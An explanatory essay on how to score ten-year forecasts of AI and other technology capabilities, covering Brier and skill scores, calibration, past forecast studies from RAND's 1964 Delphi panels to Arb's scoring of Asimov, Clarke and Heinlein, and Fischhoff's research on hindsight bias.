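# Ten-year forecasts of specific AI capabilities: why they miss, and how to score them fairly

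## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

A forecast of AI capabilities is a statement about what machines will be able to do by some later date. Researchers and inventors have published lists of such forecasts since the 1960s, often looking ten or more years ahead. By most tallies, many of the specific capabilities did not arrive on time or in the form described. How bad that record looks depends a good deal on who scores it and what they choose to count.

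One example is the claim that a robot will fold laundry as well as a person within ten years. AI researchers estimated dates for a version of this claim in a 2016 survey. It could mean that a robot does the job in a test run by its makers, that a company sells such a robot, or that robots do a noticeable share of the world's folding. Whether the claim is true in 2026 depends on which meaning is used.

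Sunday Robotics, a company developing a home robot, reported in 2026 that its latest model folded laundry successfully in 99.1% of attempts, in places where it had not trained. The test included inside-out trousers, 8XL shirts and clothes knocked to the floor halfway through a fold, according to the robotics site humanoid.guide, which notes that the company ran and reported the test itself. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a French robot from Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a claimed success rate of 99.5%. It folded only white towels, at 68% of a human worker's rate. That robot may be as reliable as a person, but it is slower and clearly handles a narrower range of garments.

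There is also a commercial product, Isaac 0, a stationary folding robot that the San Francisco startup Weave Robotics began delivering in February 2026 for about 8,000 dollars. According to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*, it takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load and handles T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops alone, while a human operator takes over remotely for trousers, underwear and pillowcases. KTVU's *San Francisco tech company debuts laundry-folding robot* adds that it could not fold large blankets or bedsheets, and that the company at first shipped only to the Bay Area. It is debatable whether a robot that sometimes needs a remote operator has met the claim. An earlier Japanese folding robot, Laundroid, raised great expectations but never went on sale because its makers could not overcome its high cost and poor reliability, as Nakamura (2026) recalls in *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか*.

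Laundry-folding robots are nowhere near wide use. Weave claimed that its robots together folded more than 1,000 pounds of laundry a week. New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* concluded from that figure that either few of the robots were working or they had shipped only recently.

The gap between these levels can mislead in both directions. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes Benjie Holson, a roboticist who thought home robots were 15 years away and published a set of household challenges for them in September 2025. Robots beat his test within months, which is surprising as a demonstration but rather weak evidence about how many homes will have a robot in 2030.

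### The terms

The laundry claim is a feature-level forecast, which is a claim that one specific capability or product will, or will not, exist by a stated date. A trend forecast is a claim about an aggregate quantity, such as the cost of computing or an average over many benchmarks. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about, here ten years.

A forecast's resolution criteria are the written test of whether it came true, and the assessor is the person who applies that test. Most old forecasts came without criteria. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review of forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades depending on whether "wide"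 means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 trend forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 leaves much less room for dispute.

Careful wording reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. About 8% of questions on Metaculus, a website where people attach probabilities to precisely worded questions, have historically been annulled (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). The same paper describes a system that used AI agents to write 1,499 questions with horizons of about three months or less. A human expert checked 100 of them, and three needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. A source has far more time to disappear over ten years.

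### From hit rates to the Brier score

A forecaster's hit rate, the share of their forecasts that came true, means little unless they also said how confident they were. As Muehlhauser points out, we should think very differently of someone who gets half their predictions right after giving each a 90% chance and someone who gets half right after giving each a 50% chance. Only the second person was right as often as they expected to be.

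Verbal probabilities are too vague to replace numbers. Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, told a conference panel that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He also said that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give numbers, since the best they can do is tie.

The Brier score is the usual way to combine confidence and outcome in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The two forecasters above each got half their predictions right, so the one who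 said 90% scores 0.41 and would have done better by saying 50% on every question, as the other did, for a score of 0.25.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain. For a yes-or-no question, his scores therefore run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. Scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

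### Why the gap is squared

Brier worried that forecasters would write down whatever gave a good score instead of what they believed. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if a forecaster can never expect a better score by stating something other than their real belief, and "strictly proper" if any other statement gives a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory. It treats higher scores as better, whereas most of the more recent literature treats lower scores as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

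For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and writes down q. The expected cost is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero only when q = p, so only an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

Scoring a forecast by the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome, instead of the squared gap, rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but saying 100% lowers it to 0.30. Kolassa warns against this rule in *The Brier score and its decomposition* because forecasters do best under it by rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.30.

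### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level they use. One forecast cannot show this, so an assessor has to sort many forecasts by stated probability and count. Kolassa works through an invented set of 64:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
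| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The middle of the table is fine and the ends are overconfident: two "impossible" events happened and one "certain" event didn't. The Brier score for the whole set is 0.199, which one can split into three parts. Miscalibration adds 0.012. The difficulty of the questions adds 0.249, which is what a forecaster would have scored by giving the overall frequency (30 events in 64) every time. And the forecaster earns back 0.061 for resolution, in the technical sense of telling likelier events from less likely ones. (This has nothing to do with resolution criteria, unfortunately.)

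Calibration is therefore only a small part of the score here, and by itself it is easy to fake. In Muehlhauser's example, a person who forecasts coin flips at 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are uninformative.

### Baselines and the skill score

Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, which is why difficulty matters so much in that example. Suppose one in twenty capabilities on a list arrives by its date. A forecaster who gives every capability a 5% chance scores 0.0475, which looks excellent, and one who says "no" to all of them is right 95% of the time. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, warns that the most common outcome dominates the percentage of correct forecasts, and that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without skill.

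The remedy is a baseline, a simple rival forecast for the same items. Muehlhauser suggests a poll of broadly educated people taken at the time, or a straight-line extrapolation where past data exist. For a single capability there is usually no line to extend, which leaves the poll or one fixed probability for every item. The skill score then is

1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

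It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline, and negative for one who does worse.

Brier's original paper includes an example of ten rain forecasts, in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. In modern units the forecaster scored 0.095. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill score is 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. If climate records had suggested 20%, that baseline would have scored 0.22, for a skill score of 0.57. Against a flat 50%, which scores 0.25, the skill score is 0.62. None of these baselines is absurd, so an assessor who picks one after seeing the results has some room to make the forecaster look better or worse.

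About 29% of the questions in Bosse and colleagues' set resolved as "yes", so forecasting 29% for every question would have scored roughly 0.21. The best AI model in their main comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134, a skill of about 0.35. Those questions ran for weeks, so these scores can't be used to judge what counts as a good score over ten years.

Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, which matters most for short lists of forecasts. Suppose a single forecast is compared with a baseline of 20%. The Brier skill score divides the forecaster's squared error by 0.64 if the event happens and by 0.04 if it doesn't, so the same error counts sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% would then get the best expected score by writing down about 6%. The advantage of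 such hedging fades as independent forecasts accumulate, and it never arises with a flat 50% baseline, where the divisor is always 0.25.

Luck can also obscure which forecaster is better. Bosse and colleagues observe that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poor 60% one. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 60% can expect to score only 0.01 worse per question than someone who says 70%, while chance moves the gap on any one question by about nine times that. It takes some 340 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. A list of thirty AI capabilities is too short, particularly as one advance in, say, robot hands could settle several items at once.

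### Scoring after the fact

All of this assumes that someone fixed the criteria, probabilities and baseline before the outcome was known. Hindsight scoring means judging a forecast by standards chosen afterwards, which can wrongly hurt or help the forecaster.

The harm comes from hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1970s. Tetlock told the same Harvard panel that people often predict very poorly and then have great confidence in their explanations afterwards. A reader with this bias faults the forecaster either way. If the folding robot arrives, the reader thinks the forecast was obvious, and if it doesn't, the reader thinks it was foolish to expect a machine to cope with a crumpled shirt. The baseline protects against the first complaint, since it shows how a simple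 rival forecast does on the same items. The stated probability helps with the second, because a miss at 30% is a much smaller error than a miss at 90%.

Forecasters can benefit from loose wording. Suppose someone had said in 2016, without further detail, that there was an 80% chance of a robot folding laundry as well as a person by 2026. They can now point to the 99.1% success rate and claim a hit, for a penalty of 0.04. A critic can point just as truthfully to the remote operator and the slow towels and call it a miss, for a penalty of 0.64.

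## Long-range technology forecasts scored after the fact, 1964 to 2023

Vague wording has been a problem since the first well-known study of this kind. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* for the RAND Corporation. They asked six panels of experts when they expected advances in fields including automation, space travel and weapons.

They used the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had developed to get a group judgement without the drawbacks of a committee. The experts answer a written questionnaire separately, for instance by giving the year they expect a machine to do some task. The organisers then send everyone a summary, usually the median year and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and ask the people outside that range to explain themselves. The experts read these explanations, which are anonymous, and answer again.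 After a few rounds the dates tend to move closer together. Anonymity keeps the panel from deferring to its most senior member, but the method doesn't fix vaguely worded questions.

One 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks how many services count as "many", and whether a machine would qualify if it did well only on IQ tests. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, so an optimistic assessor could have called the forecast half right. The panels also expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be. In a Delphi study, such a range of dates usually shows how far apart the experts' best guesses are rather than how uncertain the experts are, and experts who have all read the same articles can agree closely and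 be wrong.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002, and Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) describes Albright's method.

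Albright recruited eight judges from industry and universities, who independently rated each item on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") was for a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") for a good one that had. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant the forecast was wrong, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the hundred forecasts met that standard.

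| Best-rated items | Worst-rated items |
|---|---|
| Inexpensive high-capacity communication, worldwide and local | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power |
| Direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers | Inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence |
| Many applications for lasers and masers | Human hibernation for hours or days |

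The scale mixes whether an innovation arrived with how much it impressed the judge. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. An item that four judges rated "Bingo" and four rated "Not Yet" would average exactly 2 and pass, although half the panel thought it hadn't happened. The judges differed greatly over how many of the innovations had occurred. They agreed most on plainly worded items such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

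The results also varied by field. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Albright found about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication to be correct, compared with less than about half in all other fields. His explanation was that computing and communications equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable before 1967. Kahn and Wiener could therefore extend an existing trend in those fields, but they had none to extend for human hibernation.

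Whether 45% is a good result is hard to tell, because nobody polled other experts about the same items in 1967. But Kahn and Wiener did say roughly how confident they were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the items to arrive, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a "great likelihood" of arriving, which might mean a probability as low as 65% for each.

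Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the same book also lists 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener considered "substantially less likely" and described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If the items on the main list were more likely than that, their probabilities had to be above 83%.

The forecasts were overconfident under both readings. Giving each of the hundred items a 90% chance and getting 45 right produces a Brier score of 0.45. At 75%, which fits the milder reading, the score is 0.34. Saying 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. Changing a few of the judges' ratings would not make the 90% forecasts well calibrated, because 45 of the 55 misses would have to become hits.

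Kahn and Wiener write in their introduction that they did not mean to predict anything in particular, and they call the book a framework for speculation. Muehlhauser takes this disclaimer to cover their broad scenarios but not their list, which is reasonable because they put a number on the list.

### Counting dates and counting arrivals

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) reports the least favourable figures. Fye's team examined forecasts that each gave a year for a technological event. As Kott and Perconti explain, they counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For a forecast made in 2016 for 2026, the event would have had to happen between 2023 and 2029. About 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons of up to ten years passed this test, and only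 14% of the longer ones did.

That drop is worse than it looks, because the window grows with the horizon. A 20-year forecast has a 12-year window, twice as wide as that of a ten-year forecast. The 14% includes only forecasts whose technology arrived within the window. A 1980 forecast of an invention for 2000 failed if the invention never came, but also if it came in 1990 or 2010.

*Futurism's Track Record* tracked down many past technology predictions and gives its author's impression that futurists tended to be right about feasibility but too optimistic about timelines. This is an impression rather than a count, but if it is correct, scoring forecasts on their dates will give much worse results than scoring them on whether the technology arrived at all.

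Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, used a test of the second sort. They collected forecasts of military technology around 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. They removed forecasts that were too vague to assess and reduced the rest to 81 plain statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They also dropped the forecasters' caveats, so a claim that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a claim that it would be.

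Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the Army then assessed the statements, each covering only the fields they knew. A statement counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built a complete system and qualified it through tests, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. The assessors could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true". When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing answer instead of an average, and gave special weight to whoever knew the field best. The average score for all 81 statements was 0.76.

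They also report that 66 of the same 81 statements (81%) were at least half true, and that 89% pointed to a direction of research in which there had been significant advances and people were still investing. That last test seems to me far too generous a measure of forecasting accuracy, because a forecast of commercial fusion power would have passed it in most decades since the 1950s.

Even the 0.76 needs careful interpretation. The list includes a forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, and another that no ground or air platform would have electromagnetic guns. They can't both be true and are unlikely to both be false, so the pair would probably produce one hit whatever happened. Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that arrived without being forecast by anyone on their list, which they regard as a profound limitation. The timing worked against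 the forecasters, though, because the assessors gave their verdicts by 2018, two years before most of the forecasts were due.

The two studies used different scoring rules and horizons, so the gap between 14% and 76% doesn't show that soldiers forecast better than civilians. Fye's team required the event to happen near a stated year, while Kott and Perconti gave full credit for anything that existed by 2020, however early it appeared, and partial credit for things that partly existed. Fye's team also excluded horizons above 20 years as outliers, and Kott and Perconti studied those longer horizons. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a 2016 forecast of a laundry-folding robot counts as correct once one company sells one, even if hardly anyone buys it. They argue that adoption depends on markets (or, for weapons, on wars) and that one should forecast it separately. That's sensible, as long as readers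 don't take the hit rate as a measure of how much the world changed.

Scores in Kott and Perconti's study again differed widely between fields. The 38 statements about sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0044, or 0.035 if "half true" no longer counts as true). The difference fits what Albright found for 1967, although Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious.

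They also compare their result with a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would occur within 30 years and that the other nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions (72%) were right. But a person tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is rather weak support for long-range forecasting.

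### Why the record is hard to learn from

Muehlhauser looked into these studies to find out how much Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for, could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He noticed that most arguments about long-range forecasting were anecdotal, with people who think it works citing a few old forecasts that now look prescient and skeptics citing a few that failed badly.

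Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, Mullins (2018), from the same researchers as Fye's study, this time covering only long-range forecasts. Mullins publicly registered the plan before doing the work, which left less room to choose standards afterwards, but he used a slightly different set of source documents than planned. Muehlhauser found these results hard to learn from too.

Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast said that the United States would have approximately 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Mullins found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from 15. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. The available sources had figures for some years but not for 2000 exactly, and it was unclear what counted as a city. Both forecasts were about population,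 which governments have long measured. Finding out decades later how well a machine did some household task in a given year is unlikely to be easier.

Muehlhauser complains of vague wording, missing probabilities and missing baselines, any one of which would be enough to spoil most of the old lists. He adds that the forecasters usually had little incentive to be accurate. Organisers rarely had a concrete plan to check the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever checked them. The forecasters also weren't competing with others on the same questions, so they probably gained more from an exciting list than from an accurate one.

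It is also unclear which methods worked. If forecasts based on data turn out to be better than forecasts from expert panels, the method could be responsible, or people may use data where data exist and those questions may be easier. To tell the difference, researchers would have to assign methods to questions at random and then wait ten years or more for the results.

Finally, Muehlhauser doubts how relevant the old record is to modern forecasters. Many of his colleagues had practised giving calibrated probabilities and knew the research on what good forecasters do, unlike a Delphi panel in 1964. This makes it somewhat unfair to judge modern forecasters by the old record, but it also means they have hardly any long-range record of their own.

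I think his conclusion is right for questions such as "what share of long-range forecasts come true?", where the answer depends mostly on the scoring. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore the record entirely. He accepts that some forecasts are clearly true or false under any sensible reading. For example, people were not hibernating for months in 2000. Kahn and Wiener were also so overconfident that disputes over how to score many of the individual items would not change that finding.

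### Does accuracy fall with the horizon?

Philip Tetlock's work avoids most of these problems, though it covers politics and economics, not technology. In the studies behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts for probabilities on questions with horizons of 1 to 25 years. The possible answers covered every case without overlapping. A state's borders, for example, could stay the same, expand or contract. Tetlock could therefore calculate how well a "dart-throwing chimp" would do by giving each answer the same chance, a baseline that the technology lists lack.

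Tetlock says that expert accuracy in these studies declined *toward* chance five years out. People sometimes cite the studies as evidence for a stronger claim, that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Tetlock also says there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead beyond the excruciatingly obvious, apart from lucky hits. Muehlhauser checked the published scores and found a smaller difference between short and long horizons than he had assumed.

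More importantly, the data in the book barely reached ten years. By 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so "long-term" in the results usually means three to five years. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project mostly used horizons of one to six months. Evidence for ten-year forecasting was therefore lacking largely because too few forecasts were old enough to score.

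The longer forecasts have since come due, and Tetlock and colleagues reported results at horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster on the topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. The horizon at which forecasting stops working therefore seems to depend on the subject.

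These results are hard to carry over to technology. Borders and nuclear arsenals rarely change, so "no change" is a strong forecast even over 25 years, and a cautious expert can score well by staying close to it. But when people are actively trying to build a new capability, forecasting that it won't exist gets riskier as the horizon lengthens. A forecaster has to judge how quickly that risk grows, and the studies of political experts are little help with that.

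### The case for the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, gives the most favourable reading of the record in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics replied that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future. To test their claim, he looked for people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, and asked the firm Arb Research to score their non-fiction.

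Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three authors' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions about technology. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. It scored each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which includes near misses), and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it).

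Karnofsky leaves the ambiguous group out of his percentages. The table gives his counts for predictions of 30 years or more, and the last column treats the ambiguous group as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
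| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky's case rests partly on these rates and partly on his view that many of Asimov's hits were hard to foresee. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books. These predictions are specific and hold up well. Asimov also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky acknowledges that Heinlein did badly, with one hit and 16 misses among his difficult predictions.

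He accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident but treats that as a separate failing. He considers Kahn and Wiener's 45% a respectable rate for interesting predictions, and thinks their mistake was to present them with so much certainty. The distinction is fair, because someone whose long-range predictions come true 45% of the time can be very useful to a person who knows to discount them.

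Karnofsky also argues that modern AI forecasts deserve more trust than the Big Three's. The novelists were mostly guessing off the cuff, while AI forecasters can draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took thousands of hours, and many of them have trained in stating probabilities. He thinks that even forecasts only as good as Asimov's would be reason enough to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. That conclusion depends relatively little on the track record, since a modest chance of a huge change can be worth preparing for.

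### Objections and replies

The blogger Dan Luu disagrees with Karnofsky and Arb. *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) summarises his argument that the record of futurists is overall quite bad, and that this counts against current attempts to forecast the long-range future.

Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Several made too few checkable predictions to rate properly. Among those he could score, Patrick Dixon did best with 10%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%. People with deep knowledge of their own industry seemed to him to do much better, particularly Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, who saw early how important the web browser would become. But he picked these examples from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison.

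Luu complains that Karnofsky rounds up. He argues that a near miss is still a miss, and that leaving near misses out makes the forecaster look better. The effect is moderate on the overall rates in the table but large for some groups of predictions. Among Asimov's predictions about what technology could do, Arb found 11 right, 4 wrong and 8 ambiguous. That gives 73% without the ambiguous ones and 48% if they all count as wrong. Some of the eight may be too vague to score as right or wrong, so the fair figure is probably in between.

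Luu also objects to many of the hits. Arb marked as right some passages that said only that something "may well" happen, and one that was a series of questions about computers in sport. Others said that a trend already under way would continue. Removing all of these would shorten the list and probably lower the hit rate, so it is misleading to compare Arb's percentages with those for precisely worded forecasts.

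Luu doubts that the extra effort behind modern AI forecasts helps much if the key numbers are still guesses. One elaborate model that Karnofsky relied on gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computing stopped getting cheaper after 2025, and an 88% chance if it became practically free. Luu argues that the forecast depends heavily on this one uncertain input, and that calibration training doesn't supply the missing knowledge of computer hardware. I find this convincing as a criticism of that model, but it doesn't show that careful forecasts are no better than casual ones.

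Arb's data collector has agreed that most of the entries are very far from cleanly resolvable questions. Arb offered readers five dollars for every cell it changed because of their corrections. One reader complained that Arb had marked as right Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The reader thought the forecast was wrong, and Arb changed its verdict to ambiguous. The two also disagreed about Heinlein's remark that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery. Arb took this to mean cheap commercial trips and marked it wrong, but the reader took it to mean that only the money was lacking.

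Using a language model as the assessor doesn't obviously settle such disputes. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used one to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. It gave the same score as Arb on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found. But the model had generally scored more harshly than Arb at first, and Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring the scores closer, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

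Neither side has a good measure of how hard the predictions were. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for "fine" and that readers have to judge for themselves. Arb's difficulty ratings were meant to help, but oddly, both Clarke and Asimov scored higher on their difficult predictions than on their predictions overall. Clarke was right on 58% of his difficult predictions and 47% of all of them, and Asimov on 48% and 44%. The groups are small, so this may be chance. The ratings may also measure difficulty poorly, because the scorers were guessing what had seemed obvious half a century earlier and could already know how things had turned out.

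## Hindsight bias and the judging of forecasts, from 1975

Arb's scorers had to guess how hard a prediction had seemed before anyone knew the answer, and people are bad at this. The evidence starts with three experiments in a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

### Fischhoff's experiments

In the first experiment, participants read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the terrain, while the British commanders were used to fighting on plains. Participants then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible outcomes.

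Fischhoff randomly assigned the participants to five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage plus a final sentence giving the outcome, a different one for each group, so three of the four outcomes were false. This let Fischhoff test whether people judge an outcome likelier simply because they believe it happened. The table gives the average probabilities from one run, with 20 people in each group.

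| Outcome | Group that read no outcome | Group that read this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, which gave 24 comparisons like the four in the table. The probability people assigned to the reported outcome rose in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Only 2.1% of those who had read an outcome called it inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

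Participants also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was on a seven-point scale, and the outcome changed which facts seemed important. In one run, the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" received an average rating of 5.78 from people who thought the British had won, 4.11 from those who thought the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 from those who had read no outcome.

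In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave everyone an outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. This barely helped, and the average rise was still 9.2 points. In the third, he asked participants to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't.

The third experiment is the closest to what an assessor does with an old forecast. Suppose people in 2016 would have given some capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2026, and it arrived. A forecaster who said 50% has a skill score of 0.61 against that baseline. But if nobody polled people in 2016, the assessor has to guess what they would have said. A guess nine points too high raises the baseline to 29% and lowers the forecaster's skill score to 0.50.

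### Misremembering one's own forecasts

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memory of their own earlier forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip. These included a meeting between Nixon and Mao, and a US-Soviet agreement on a joint space programme.

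Two weeks to several months after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to fill in the questionnaire again with the same probabilities as before. Students who couldn't remember a number had to reconstruct it. The students then said which of the events they believed had happened.

About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Memory was less biased for events they thought had not happened, with only 57% mostly remembering lower probabilities than they had given. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may take less notice when something fails to happen. They also point out that the trips could have been cancelled, and that the students may later have forgotten this doubt.

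The students' remembered forecasts also contained few surprises. The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cites this experiment in its advice to analysts and observes that they rarely appear very surprised by the events they follow.

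Making a forecast didn't seem to reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecasts what they would have said before the trip, and their answers showed much the same bias. A forecaster who said a number aloud but didn't write it down may therefore recall their earlier view no more accurately than someone who never gave a number.

Fischhoff and Beyth feared that people who remember few surprises would see no reason to forecast differently. This is plausible but hard to show. Silverstein (2025) notes in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* that researchers had long assumed hindsight bias makes people more confident in later judgements, though he knew of no direct evidence for this.

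### How large the bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found what they call a small correlation, 0.17, between knowing the outcome and the probability people gave it. They estimate that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. The other review's correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so the two reviews agree closely. Both found larger effects for "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. For real events, which forecasts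 are about, the bias is therefore probably somewhat smaller than these averages.

Replications of the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public register of replications, lists three of Fischhoff's paper. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a larger effect than the reviews had, d = 0.60. They also used 608 people to repeat a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff and found d = 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

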